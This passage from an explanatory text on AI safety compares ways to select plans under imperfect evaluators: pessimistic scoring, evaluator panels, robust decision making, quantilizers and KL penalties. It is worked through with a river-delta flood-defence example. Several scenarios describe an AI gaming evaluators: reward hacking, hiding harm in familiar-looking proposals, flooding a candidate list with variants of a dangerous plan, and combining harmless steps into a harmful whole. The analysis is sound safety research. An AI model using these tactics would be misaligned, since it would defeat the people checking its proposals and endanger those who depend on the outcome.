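The formula also needs a value of *u* for every plan. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) get one from a second neural network. Their evaluator is a reward model, a network that estimates how good an answer is. Each of its layers turns an answer into a long list of numbers, called features. Yu and colleagues sample ordinary answers from the generator and train a small predictor network to reproduce the reward model's features for them. The predictor tends to get the features wrong on unusual answers, and its squared error serves as *u*. The method reverses a technique called curiosity, which gives a learning agent extra reward for reaching situations that its predictor gets wrong.

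They tested it with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which produced up to 512 candidate answers per question. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. They then applied it to new GSM8K questions and to two harder tests, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, which is not about mathematics. Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any number of candidates, then the accuracy at N = 512, both in percent.

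| Test | Reward model's score | Score with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 from 71.5 to 81.1 percent. That is a large gain for a method that needs no new human labels and adds little computation. Accuracy with the penalty peaked at 82.6 percent and then declined slightly as N increased, although the paper describes the improvement as monotonic.

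The last column is harder to interpret because, on both of the harder tests, the best rule was to ignore the reward model's score and take the answer with the smallest penalty. That rule favors typical answers rather than answers whose estimated value is stable, since the predictor never estimates value. Yu and colleagues use unusualness as a stand-in for uncertainty, which worked here because the reward model's worst mistakes were on unusual answers.

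One of their examples suggests what the predictor was detecting. Among 1,000 answers to a problem about laundry, the one the reward model scored highest was long, orderly and wrong, and it ignored the instruction to put the final number after a special marker. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. On another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th place to first. In this setting, bad answers with high scores often look odd. But bad plans did not stand out this way in the planning tasks that Tian and colleagues studied, and novelty scores failed to identify them. There is little reason to expect bad infrastructure proposals to look odd, and no reason to expect it when the author has hidden some harm and knows the usual format.

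The details of the predictor also matter. When Yu and colleagues used a larger network that reproduced the features more accurately, it did so for unusual answers too, and final accuracy fell slightly. When they replaced the reward model's features with those of a random network, the best final accuracy was only 74.9 percent. Final accuracy was less sensitive to the weight on the penalty, staying between about 80 and 81 percent over a fairly wide range of weights.

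Yu and colleagues also prove a guarantee in a simplified setting. They treat each answer as a point in space and assume that its true value depends only on some of its features, the familiar ones. The reward model is exactly right about these and may be wrong about everything else. If the candidates follow a normal distribution, best-of-N loses a fixed share of the highest true value available among them:

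$$1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}},$$

where ρ is the standard deviation of the reward model's error divided by that of the true value. With ρ = 1 the loss is 29 percent. The pessimistic rule's loss stays below a limit that does not depend on N, while the best available value keeps growing, so its share of the loss shrinks to nothing.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the reward model is wrong only about unfamiliar features, since penalizing unfamiliarity is then bound to help. The theory also doesn't reproduce the effect that motivated it, which was a drop in real accuracy on GSM8K as N grew. In the theory's setting, the true value of best-of-N's choice keeps rising with N and only falls behind, as one would expect from thin-tailed errors.

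### Limiting the whole selection rule

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply pessimism to the rule that selects plans and leave the individual scores alone. Their reasoning starts from how wrong the scores can be on average. Let *Q(i)* be the probability that the generator proposes plan *i*, and let *P(i)* be the probability that the rule selects it. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the average squared error of the score on plans drawn from the generator. Then the average size of the error on selected plans satisfies

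$$\mathbb{E}_{i\sim P}\,|S_i - V_i| \;\le\; \sqrt{C(P)\,\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C(P)=\mathbb{E}_{i\sim P}\!\left[\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}\right].$$

*C(P)* is large when the rule favours plans that the generator rarely proposes. A rule that always selects one particular plan, which the generator proposes one time in 50, has *C* = 50. The more a rule concentrates on rare plans, the less accurate its scores may be, even if they are accurate on common ones.

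Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, therefore maximizes the expected score minus a penalty proportional to *C(P)* − 1. The solution is

$$P(i) = Q(i)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{S_i - c}{\beta}\right),$$

where β is the strength of the penalty and the constant *c* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm estimates *c* from one batch of candidates. It then goes through a second batch, accepts each plan with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

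With β = 0.05 in the three-plan example, InferenceTimePessimism selects the first plan 95 percent of the time and the overrated third plan 5 percent of the time, for an average true value of 0.877. Adding candidates makes the sampling more accurate but does not make the search more aggressive, because β controls that separately. A penalty on the KL divergence, which Gans analyses as part of how companies train chatbots, is weaker against rare plans because it makes the weights grow exponentially with the score. With β = 0.005, the KL penalty selects the third plan 69 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for InferenceTimePessimism. No formula of this kind is safe at every setting, and InferenceTimePessimism also selects the third plan every time when β is below 0.0004.

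Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, the algorithm's expected true value falls short of that of any other rule $P^*$ by at most a constant times $\sqrt{C(P^*)\,\varepsilon^2}$. They also prove that every method that works from samples and scores loses at least a quarter of that quantity in some case, so no such method can improve the guarantee by more than a constant factor. For best-of-N, they find cases in which the loss grows like $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$. Even with an ideal N, the loss can be of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. If ε is 0.001, that is 0.01, or ten times ε. They call their algorithm scaling-monotonic, meaning that its performance never falls below the guaranteed level, though it can decline with N if it starts above that level.

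The guarantee is much less useful for a plan like the organism. If the generator proposes it once in 10,000 attempts, *C* is 10,000 for a rule that always selects it, and the possible shortfall is about 100 times ε. If values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the algorithm could miss out on the organism's entire value without violating the guarantee. Choosing the right β also requires estimating ε, which requires plans with known true values.

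A second limitation is that the algorithm stays close to the plans the generator usually produces. This helps against an exploiting plan that turns up only in a long search. But if the generator deliberately put a weak point into a tenth of its dike designs, those designs would be common enough that the algorithm would not exclude them.

### Is this too conservative?

Yu and colleagues call InferenceTimePessimism overly conservative in practice, objecting that it penalizes every departure from the generator's usual output equally, whether or not the evaluator is likely to be wrong about it. The criticism carries some weight because Adam Block is an author of both their paper and Huang and colleagues' paper. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm's accuracy holds steady as N grows, but Yu and colleagues say it has trouble beating best-of-N with a well-chosen N for most combinations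 of generator and reward model.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, found something similar on GSM8K and two other sets of questions with checkable answers. As they increased N from 1 to 1,024, best-of-N improved and then got worse, while InferenceTimePessimism improved and then stopped improving. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a different method, a variant of best-of-N that provably avoids reward hacking, but acknowledges the same concern, that the variant "may still be too conservative in practice."

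In the three-plan example, the quantity $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ for always selecting the best plan is about 0.31, but the actual shortfall at β = 0.05 is only 0.02. The worst-case guarantee is overly cautious because it has to allow for errors that fall exactly where they do the most damage, while most errors fall elsewhere.

Hsu and colleagues try to be cautious only where necessary. For each question, their method sets the weighting of candidates between linear, as in InferenceTimePessimism, and exponential, which strongly favours the top scores. The weighting is closer to linear when many candidates score near the maximum, which the researchers call a heavy tail, and closer to exponential when high scores are rare, on the grounds that the few excellent answers are worth finding. The method reached higher accuracy than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided best-of-N's decline.

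This may be the wrong adjustment for unverifiable plans. The method measures the distribution of scores, but the distribution of errors is what matters (the heavy tails in *Catastrophic Goodhart* were tails of errors). In the delta, the organism could be the one plan with a very high score among hundreds of ordinary ones. Under Hsu and colleagues' rule, this would be a reason for optimism, even if the high score came from a mistake.

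The experiments supporting this criticism also count every wrong answer as equally bad. A rule that gives up several correct answers to avoid one wrong one could be sensible if the wrong answer might cost 400 billion dollars and nobody could undo it, even though the same rule looks foolish on arithmetic problems.

### Several evaluators

A panel gives a more direct measure of spread, since its members can score the same plan separately. Suppose two hydrologists each expect the organism to cut losses by 95 percent, and a fisheries biologist, who counts the damage to fishing, scores it at −10. The average is 60, higher than the dikes' 50. But the panel would choose the dikes if it used the lowest score, −10, or the average minus one standard deviation, about 10. If a third hydrologist had replaced the biologist, the scores might have been 95, 95 and 93, and the organism would have looked exceptionally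 stable.

A panel can also reject any plan to which a single member objects. If each of three evaluators misses 10 percent of harmful plans, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same plan with probability

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or 0.1 percent. But suppose that 5 percent of harmful plans are beyond all of them, perhaps because the harm involves a chemical process that no one has studied. Then the panel misses at least 5 percent, fifty times as many. Adding evaluators hardly helps. If their other mistakes are independent, three evaluators together miss 5.01 percent, and a hundred still miss 5 percent.

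The calculation for independent evaluators can be too optimistic even when nothing is beyond the whole panel. Suppose that half of harmful plans are easy to recognize and each evaluator misses 1 percent of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 19 percent. Each evaluator still misses 10 percent overall. Even if their mistakes on any given plan are independent, all three miss a harmful plan with probability

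$$\tfrac12(0.01^3 + 0.19^3) \approx 0.0034,$$

which is more than three times the estimate of 0.1 percent. Evaluators who never speak to each other will still fail together when the same plans are hard for everyone.

People can check for this by planting known harmful plans among the real ones and counting how often the evaluators miss the same ones. The test is worth doing, but it covers only harms that somebody knows how to plant. The people who design it probably can't recognize the 5 percent that no evaluator can catch.

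Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking without eliminating it, as Yu and colleagues report. In Tian and colleagues' Wall task, a penalty for disagreement among five predictors also helped, but less than the round-trip check. Companies tend to train only one reward model per domain because of the expense. Five copies of one model with different instructions would be cheaper, but they would have most of the same gaps.

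A rule that lets any member reject a plan also rejects some good plans. If each evaluator wrongly objects to 10 percent of good plans, and these mistakes are independent, a panel of three rejects 27 percent of them. Shared errors make the panel less safe than it looks, but they have a small benefit here, because evaluators who wrongly object to the same plans reject fewer good plans in total.

### Many possible futures

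Even a single evaluator with a single model has to make assumptions about the future, such as how fast the sea will rise. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed robust decision making for cases where people cannot agree on how probable those assumptions are. They described the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a book from RAND, a policy research institute. Analysts using it start with candidate plans and look for the futures in which each would fail. In a conventional analysis, they would first settle on a forecast and then look for the best plan under it.

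For the delta, analysts would first list the plans, the uncertain facts and the measure of success. Suppose the uncertain facts are whether the sea rises slowly or fast and whether the organism harms the fisheries, which gives four futures. Success is measured as the benefit over fifty years compared with doing nothing, in billions of dollars. A real study would simulate thousands of futures with a computer model.

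The analysts next calculate each plan's regret in each future by subtracting its value from that of the best plan for that future. If the dikes and the organism are the only plans, the organism's largest regret is 400, in the future where the sea rises slowly and the organism does harm. The dikes' largest regret is 70, in the future where the sea rises fast and the organism would have been harmless, because water then often overtops the dikes and they save only 20 billion.

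They then look for what a plan's bad futures have in common and try to design a plan without that weakness. The dikes do badly when the sea rises fast, so the engineers propose dikes built from movable sections, with gates that let muddy river water settle on sinking land. Every five years, crews measure the sea level and the height of the land, then add sections or change how often they open the gates. Suppose nobody has built dikes like these before. The analysts add the new plan to the list and recalculate the regrets. Each cell gives the plan's value, with its regret in brackets.

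| Plan | Slow rise, organism harmless | Fast rise, organism harmless | Slow rise, organism harmful | Fast rise, organism harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dikes | 50 (40) | 20 (70) | 50 (0) | 20 (45) | 70 |
| Organism | 90 (0) | 90 (0) | −350 (400) | −350 (415) | 415 |
| Movable dikes and gates | 45 (45) | 65 (25) | 45 (5) | 65 (0) | 45 |

The movable dikes are the best plan in only one of the four futures, but they are never more than 45 billion behind the best plan. They save more when the sea rises fast because there is more damage to prevent. Lempert and his co-authors also let analysts set a tolerable regret and count the futures in which each plan stays within it, instead of always choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case regret. With a tolerance of 50 billion, the movable dikes pass in all four futures, the ordinary dikes in three and the organism in two.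 The people responsible then discuss whether the remaining bad futures are plausible enough to matter, and the cycle can start again.

Preferring the plan with the most stable value would favor doing nothing, which is worth exactly 0 in every future. Comparing plans by their largest regret avoids this problem. Doing nothing has a largest regret of 90, which is higher than that of either the ordinary dikes or the movable ones.

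The winning plan, the movable dikes, is also the least familiar. It does well because people can adjust it as they learn more, and a design that allows this may be one that no engineer has tried. A robust plan can therefore fail a screen for familiar plans. Here that failure would be a useful warning, because the table's figures for the movable dikes come from a model of machinery that has never been used in a flood. If the gates tend to jam with silt, the plan's estimated value is wrong in all four columns.

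The figures in the table are estimates, and an error in the value of the best plan in a column can also distort the regrets. Suppose an AI proposes another plan that the model values at 200 billion when the sea rises slowly and the organism is harmless, and at −400 billion in the other three futures. Nobody would choose this plan, but it raises the regret in that one future to 150 billion for the ordinary dikes and 155 billion for the movable ones, so the ordinary dikes now have the smallest worst-case regret. If the 200 billion is a mistake, that error has changed the decision. Analysts can guard against this by calculating the regrets only after removing plans that they would never carry out.

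The result also depends on how thoroughly the analysts search for bad futures. In *AdvPlan-Bench*, Kapanova, Kanhai and colleagues (2026) measured this in 150 scenarios where an opponent looks for the best response to a plan. When the opponent considered one response, the plan's average advantage was 0.518, on a scale where 0.5 means the two sides are equal. When the opponent considered 16, it fell to 0.480, which put the plan slightly behind. The scenarios are synthetic and the effect is small, but a plan that has survived ten imagined futures has passed an easier test than one that has survived ten thousand.

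### Shared blind spots

Pessimistic scores, panels and regret tables all measure how much estimates vary within the evaluators' models. None of them compares those estimates with what would happen in the delta. If every model leaves out the same effect, the omission causes no disagreement, so a plan's estimated value can look stable even when it is wrong.

This applies to learned penalties too. Yu and colleagues train a predictor to reproduce features of the reward model, so if none of those features responds to some kind of harm, that harm won't add to the predictor's error. An answer with that harm can therefore receive a high score and a small penalty. Similarly, a panel's estimates will reflect the harm only if the panel includes someone who can recognize it, like the fisheries biologist.

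The clearest case is the regret table, which counts against the organism only because somebody thought of the fisheries and added two columns for futures in which they suffer. Without those columns, the table has only two futures, one with a slow rise and one with a fast rise. The organism is worth 90 billion dollars with no regret in both, which makes it the engineers' most stable plan.

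## Preferring plans that trusted people would propose

Hardly any engineer would propose the glue-secreting organism, even when it looks stable. A preference for familiar plans therefore counts against it, even if nobody knows what it does to fish. The best-studied rule of this kind is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor set out in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016). Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI alignment.

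### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a score for each plan, a reference distribution and a fraction *q* between 0 and 1. It works in three steps:

1. Draw many plans from the reference distribution, for example by asking many competent engineers for proposals.
2. Rank the plans by score.
3. Pick one at random from the top fraction *q*.

If 1,000 engineers each propose a way to protect the delta and *q* is 0.01, the evaluator ranks the proposals and picks one of the best ten at random. If *q* is 1, the evaluator picks at random from all the proposals, which amounts to imitating the engineers. As *q* approaches 0, the rule approaches a search for the highest-scoring plan that any of them might propose. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

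To write the rule as a formula, let *R(i)* be the probability that the trusted source proposes plan *i*, and let *H(i)* be the total probability of all plans with a higher score. If no two plans have the same score, the quantilizer selects plan *i* with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{1}{q}\,\min\!\big(R(i),\ \max(0,\ q-H(i))\big).$$

A plan wholly inside the top fraction becomes 1/*q* times as likely to be selected as it was before, and a plan wholly outside it is never selected. A plan on the boundary gets the remaining probability.

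### Why the guarantee holds

The formula shows that no plan becomes more than 1/*q* times likelier, so $P(i) \le R(i)/q$ for every plan. Now let *c(i)* be the hidden cost of plan *i*, meaning harm that its score leaves out. The evaluator doesn't need to know anything about this cost except that it is never negative. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[c] = \sum_i P(i)\,c(i) \;\le\; \sum_i \frac{R(i)}{q}\,c(i) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_R[c].$$

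The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of carrying out a random proposal from the trusted source. This limit is 10 times for *q* = 0.1 and 100 times for *q* = 0.01.

Suppose that one in 100,000 of the engineers' proposals has an unnoticed flaw that would cost the delta 400 billion dollars. The expected hidden cost is 4 million dollars for a random proposal and at most 400 million for one chosen by a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01. If the flaw raises the score, a rule that picks the highest-scoring of all possible proposals could select a flawed plan every time, at a cost of 400 billion.

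The proof makes no assumption about how the scores go wrong, so the limit holds even if someone has manipulated the evaluator to rank the most harmful plans first. The proof does depend on where the proposals come from and on a fair draw among the top ones. If a hostile AI writes the proposals, *R* is the distribution of an untrustworthy source, and a small multiple of that source's expected harm can still be a disaster.

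### The best rule when the harm is unknown

Taylor also proved that no other rule does better under the same restriction. Suppose the people of the delta want the limit of 1/*q* to hold whatever the hidden harms turn out to be. A rule that makes some plan more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under *R* breaks the limit if that plan is the only harmful one. The rule must therefore keep every plan's probability at or below *R(i)*/*q*. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within those caps because it gives the top-scoring plan the most probability allowed, then does the same for the next plan, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

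A related result concerns true value. Suppose each plan's true value is its score minus its hidden cost, and the average hidden cost of a trusted proposal is at most *k*. Then a quantilizer guarantees an expected true value of at least

$$\mathbb{E}_P[S] - \frac{k}{q},$$

and with a suitable *q*, no other rule can guarantee more. If even the best guarantee is worse than doing nothing, a cautious evaluator can reject all the proposals.

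This is optimality against the worst case, so it can be a poor guide when people know something about where the harm lies. For instance, the evaluator's errors are often largest at the very top of a ranking. With good evidence that the errors concentrate there, skipping the top 2 percent of plans and drawing from the next 10 percent could be an improvement. If the harm could be anywhere, skipping the top makes no sense, because it lowers the expected score while the limit on harm stays at 10 times the trusted source's.

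### The three plans again

Suppose that trusted people propose the plans in the three-plan example with the probabilities given there, 49 percent for each of the first two and 2 percent for the overrated third. With *q* = 0.5, the top half consists of the third plan's 2 percent and 48 of the first plan's 49 percent. The quantilizer then selects the third plan 4 percent of the time and the first plan 96 percent, for an expected true value of

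$$0.04\times0.4 + 0.96\times0.9 = 0.88.$$

Other values of *q* give different results, and *q* = 1 is the same as a random proposal.

| *q* | Chance of the third plan | Expected score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.621 | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.624 | 0.800 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.628 | 0.700 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At *q* = 0.02 the third plan fills the entire top fraction, so the quantilizer is certain to choose it. The theorem still holds, but it only limits the plan's probability to 50 times the original 2 percent, which is 100 percent and therefore no protection. The quantilizer does worse than a random proposal whenever *q* is below about 0.064. A quantilizer protects people from harm that is rare among trusted proposals, and *q* has to be much larger than the share of proposals that are harmful.

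### Many decisions

The guarantee covers a single decision, and the risk accumulates when people use the rule repeatedly. Suppose that one trusted proposal in a million is catastrophic. With *q* = 0.01, the chance of catastrophe is at most one in 10,000 per decision. Over 1,000 independent decisions, it can reach

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.095,$$

or about 9.5 percent. If people had carried out random trusted proposals instead, the chance over the same 1,000 decisions would have been about 0.1 percent. To keep the total below 1 percent, they would need a *q* of about 0.1, which means much weaker selection.

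Decisions can also interact. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, suppose the delta has gates that operators open on about half of all mornings, with no particular pattern. An AI takes over and quantilizes the choice each morning with *q* = 0.5, so it always takes the option with the higher score. Neither option becomes more than twice as likely on any morning, so harm that adds up from day to day can at most double. But some harm might come from the pattern. If one particular sequence of openings over 30 days would shake a dike's foundations loose, the operators would produce it by chance about once in $2^{30}$ attempts, or 1.07 billion. The AI could produce it on the first attempt, because it can double the probability of the required choice on each of the 30 mornings.

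The evaluator can avoid this by quantilizing entire sequences, drawing complete 30-day schedules from the operators and picking one from the top fraction. The limit of 1/*q* then covers harmful patterns too. But the selection becomes very weak when there are many decisions. Suppose the scores of individual decisions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the score of a sequence is their sum. Choosing each of 1,000 decisions from its own top 1 percent raises the score by an average of 2.67 per decision. Choosing one sequence of 1,000 decisions from the top 1 percent of sequences raises it by only 0.084 per decision, about 32 times less.

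A single choice can also affect many later ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that optimizing a language model's prompt can introduce a scoring shortcut into instructions that people then reuse for other tasks. If they quantilize over instructions and use the selected instructions 1,000 times, they make only one random choice, so the chance of harm stays at one in 10,000. But if that choice is bad, all 1,000 results may be bad.

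### Best-of-N and KL penalties

Nobody can list every plan that engineers might propose, so in practice the evaluator works from a sample. Suppose it draws *N* proposals and picks at random among the *k* with the highest scores. The sample contains plan *i* an average of *N R(i)* times, and each copy has at most a 1/*k* chance of selection. Therefore

$$P(i) \le \frac{N}{k}\,R(i),$$

which is the quantilizer's limit with *q* = *k*/*N*. A small sample makes the selection less precise but does not weaken the limit.

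Best-of-N is the case where *k* = 1. If the candidates come from a trusted source, taking the best of 100 makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as the source does, which is the same limit as for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01. The quantilizer scores slightly higher under that limit. With normally distributed scores, its choice averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for best-of-100. The difference can matter more when there are few plans. In the three-plan example, best-of-2 has an expected true value of 0.81, compared with 0.88 for the quantilizer with *q* = 0.5.

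The damage from best-of-N in the earlier experiments is consistent with this limit, because a cap of 512 times the generator's own rate of bad answers is no protection if the generator often gives bad answers.

A KL penalty is another way to keep a selection rule close to a reference distribution. The KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{R(i)},$$

which averages the logarithm of how many times likelier each selected plan has become. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a chatbot on people's preferences, developers commonly penalize this divergence between the new model and the model they started from. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes this as a widely adopted defence against reward hacking. The starting model has learned mainly by imitating human writing, so the penalty is a preference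 for familiar answers.

Because the divergence is an average, it can stay low even when a few rare plans become vastly more likely. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most log 100, or about 4.6. Suppose one trusted proposal in a million is harmful and the harmful ones have by far the highest scores. The quantilizer selects a harmful plan with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. A rule limited only to a KL divergence of 4.6 can select one 38 percent of the time, because it can make the harmful plans far more likely while changing the probabilities of other plans much less.

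If scores have a limited range, a penalty on the divergence also caps how much more likely a plan can become. The penalty gives each plan a probability proportional to $R(i)\,e^{S_i/\beta}$, where β is the strength of the penalty. If scores run from 0 to 1, no plan can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under *R*. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises this cap from about 22,000 to about 500 million, whereas halving *q* only doubles the quantilizer's cap. A mistake in setting β can therefore be much more serious than a similar mistake in setting *q*.

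Another way to favor familiar plans is to subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from each plan's score and select the plan with the highest result. Like any rule without randomness, this one always selects a single plan, however rarely trusted people would propose it. In the three-plan example, $S_i + 0.01\log R(i)$ is highest for the first plan, which is the right choice. But if the third plan's score rises from 0.64 to 0.66, the rule selects the third plan every time, while the quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 still selects it 4 percent of the time.

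| Rule | Most that a plan's probability can multiply | Worst chance of a one-in-a-million harm |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | 100 | 0.01% |
| Best-of-100 | 100 | 0.01% |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 | No fixed limit | 38% |
| Highest score after a familiarity penalty | No fixed limit | 100% |

The table assumes that the candidates come from the trusted source and that the harmful plans have the highest scores. With ordinary errors, the KL rule would often do much better than 38 percent.

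### Familiarity and mild optimization

A quantilizer uses familiarity to limit which plans count and mild optimization to limit how hard the evaluator searches among them. *Mild Optimization*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong, lists other ways to optimize mildly, including a proposal to penalize the time an AI spends and another for an AI that "satisfies without overdoing it."

Mildness alone offers little protection if the evaluator starts from the wrong set of plans. Suppose it draws uniformly from every possible sequence of actions a machine could take in the delta, then picks at random from the top 1 percent. Most sequences accomplish nothing, so the top 1 percent might consist largely of plans that no engineer would consider. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses decision rules including this kind of uniform quantilizer and best-of-*k*.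 It argues, roughly, that an agent with more power can reach more outcomes, so for most goals the outcomes these rules favour require power, even when the rule picks at random near the top.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested best-of-N on models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's actions. As N grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose scores were too optimistic. The researchers then tried picking at random among 75 candidates, with better odds for higher scores. They tested four settings for how strongly the odds favoured high scores, on 60 cases with ten repetitions of each. No setting was best on both measures for every type of scoring error, and the researchers call the method a modest mitigation. The setting is hard to choose because favouring high scores too strongly selects overestimated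 actions, while favouring them too weakly loses useful information in the scores.

Familiarity without mildness is also weak. If the evaluator accepts any plan that a trusted person might propose and then searches for the highest score, it can find the one proposal in a million that is catastrophic. Setting a minimum probability, such as excluding every plan that engineers would propose less than 10 percent of the time, would remove the third plan from the example. But whether a plan meets the minimum depends on how much detail its description includes. A full specification of a dike runs to thousands of pages, and no two engineers would write the same one, so every complete plan would fall below the minimum.

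The quantilizer avoids that difficulty because it doesn't compare individual plans with a threshold. If someone divides a harmful plan into 1,000 slightly different versions, each version gets a thousandth of the probability and the total stays the same. This works only if the probabilities come from the trusted source. An AI that wrote the list of candidates could fill it with versions of one dangerous plan, and a random draw from the top of that list would be likely to select one of them.

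A well-known problem with mild optimization is that an agent that aims only for a good enough result might build a maximizer to get it, since a maximizer would do the job very well. Preferring familiar plans partly solves this. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will rarely build a maximizer if such delegation would be bizarre under the reference distribution. That argument weakens as people hand more of their work to AI systems. If half the engineers in the delta would now propose letting an AI manage the gates as it sees fit, that plan is familiar and the quantilizer may well select it.

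A quantilizer never selects a plan with *R(i)* = 0, and it very rarely selects one with a tiny *R(i)*. If no engineer would propose releasing the organism, the rule will never choose it, whether it would ruin the fisheries or save the delta. The rule can select one of the best plans that engineers might have thought of, and do so more reliably than they could themselves. But it sometimes misses a much better plan because no engineer would have proposed it.

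### Choosing *q*

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, has described how a quantilizer fails when *q* is wrong. The top fraction contains too many mediocre plans if *q* is too large, and may consist entirely of high-scoring plans with serious hidden harms if *q* is too small. There may be no good value of *q* if the only way to get a high score is to do something harmful. Armstrong also considered choosing among all plans whose scores are close to the maximum, instead of taking a fixed share of proposals. This excludes mediocre plans more reliably but is more likely to leave only harmful ones.

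One way to choose *q* is to maximize the guaranteed value, $\mathbb{E}_P[S]-k/q$. In the three-plan example, only the third plan's score is too high, by 0.24, so the average overestimate is *k* = 0.02 × 0.24 = 0.0048. The guaranteed value is then 0.547 for *q* = 1, 0.611 for *q* = 0.5, 0.576 for *q* = 0.1 and 0.400 for *q* = 0.02. It is highest at *q* = 0.51, so an evaluator who knew *k* would choose about one half, even without knowing which plan was overrated.

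People have to estimate *k* from the record of trusted plans. Even for dikes, that record is seldom long enough to estimate the risks that matter most. If 1,000 comparable projects produced no catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The guarantee would then allow a 30 percent chance of catastrophe with *q* = 0.01, or 3 percent with *q* = 0.1. A cautious evaluator with that record should probably settle for a mild preference among ordinary proposals, such as choosing from the best third.

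If high scores always come with harm, as in Armstrong's case, no value of *q* helps, and the evaluator needs a better score. Armstrong suggested setting tasks for which people can already see a safe and fairly good solution, because many similar solutions probably exist near it. People can already see such a solution for the dikes.

A quantilizer can also do badly when ordinary plans can turn out much better than their scores as well as much worse. Suppose half of all trusted proposals turn out 30 billion dollars better than expected and the other half 30 billion worse, and nobody can tell which. A random proposal then has no hidden cost on average, but a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 might select only from the bad half and lose 30 billion on average. The theorem allows this because it covers hidden costs but not hidden benefits. MIRI acknowledges the problem, which is worst for decisions with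 large and unpredictable long-term effects. If the gains and losses have no known limit, only imitation (*q* = 1) keeps them in their original balance. If people know that hidden losses are small, they can safely choose the highest-scoring plan without a quantilizer.

### Finding a reference distribution

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) raised similar doubts in *MONA*, which proposes a different way to train AI agents. They argue that both the quantile and the correct distribution are hard to set. They also object that the distance in a KL penalty has no direct connection to how dangerous, hard to supervise or surprising an action is. And they point out that developers can't easily judge how strong the penalty should be if they can't detect reward hacking.

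The objection about danger is correct, and it also applies to quantilizers. A new colour of paint on the dikes might be very unfamiliar but safe, while a familiar drainage plan might slowly sink the land. The quantilizer's guarantee limits how much more harm people will suffer than they would from trusted proposals, so it helps only when those proposals are already safe enough. If engineers routinely made the same dangerous mistake, the quantilizer would make it too.

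Setting the distribution is hard partly because collecting proposals takes so much work. The evaluator needs only samples, not a probability for every plan, but choosing the best 1 percent takes at least 100 serious proposals for the delta, and each might take a team of engineers a year. People also have to decide whom to ask and what to ask them. Dike builders and ecologists would give different distributions, and a request for "bold ideas" would produce more proposals that use organisms than a request for a plan that the engineers would stake their careers on. The second request fits the guarantee better, because the guarantee requires proposals that people would be willing to carry out without further selection.

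A company could now build a quantilizer by training a language model to imitate engineers' proposals, drawing thousands of samples and ranking them with a separate model. LessWrong's *Quantilization* is therefore too pessimistic about the mechanics when it calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. It is much less certain that the samples deserve the same trust as the engineers. If the engineers would propose a catastrophic plan once in a million times but their imitator proposes it once in a thousand, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could select it 10 percent of the time.

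## Harmful plans that still look familiar

The quantilizer's guarantee covers only complete plans from trustworthy people, and it limits harm only to a multiple of the harm in their own proposals. A harmful plan can therefore still pass a familiarity screen in several ways. The evaluator may judge the plan one step at a time, or overrate it because engineers often propose it. The plan may also come from a model that imitates the engineers badly, or from an AI that nobody has reason to trust.

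### Familiar steps in a harmful combination

Suppose salt water pushes up the delta's main channel every dry season and normally stops 30 kilometres short of the intake for the largest city's drinking water. An AI proposes to raise the dikes with clay from the bed of that channel, and to hold back water in an upstream reservoir during the dry season so that crews can work on dry ground. The deeper channel lets the salt travel 15 kilometres farther, and the weaker river lets it travel another 20. Either step alone leaves the intake safe, but together they move the salt 35 kilometres and the city loses its drinking water.

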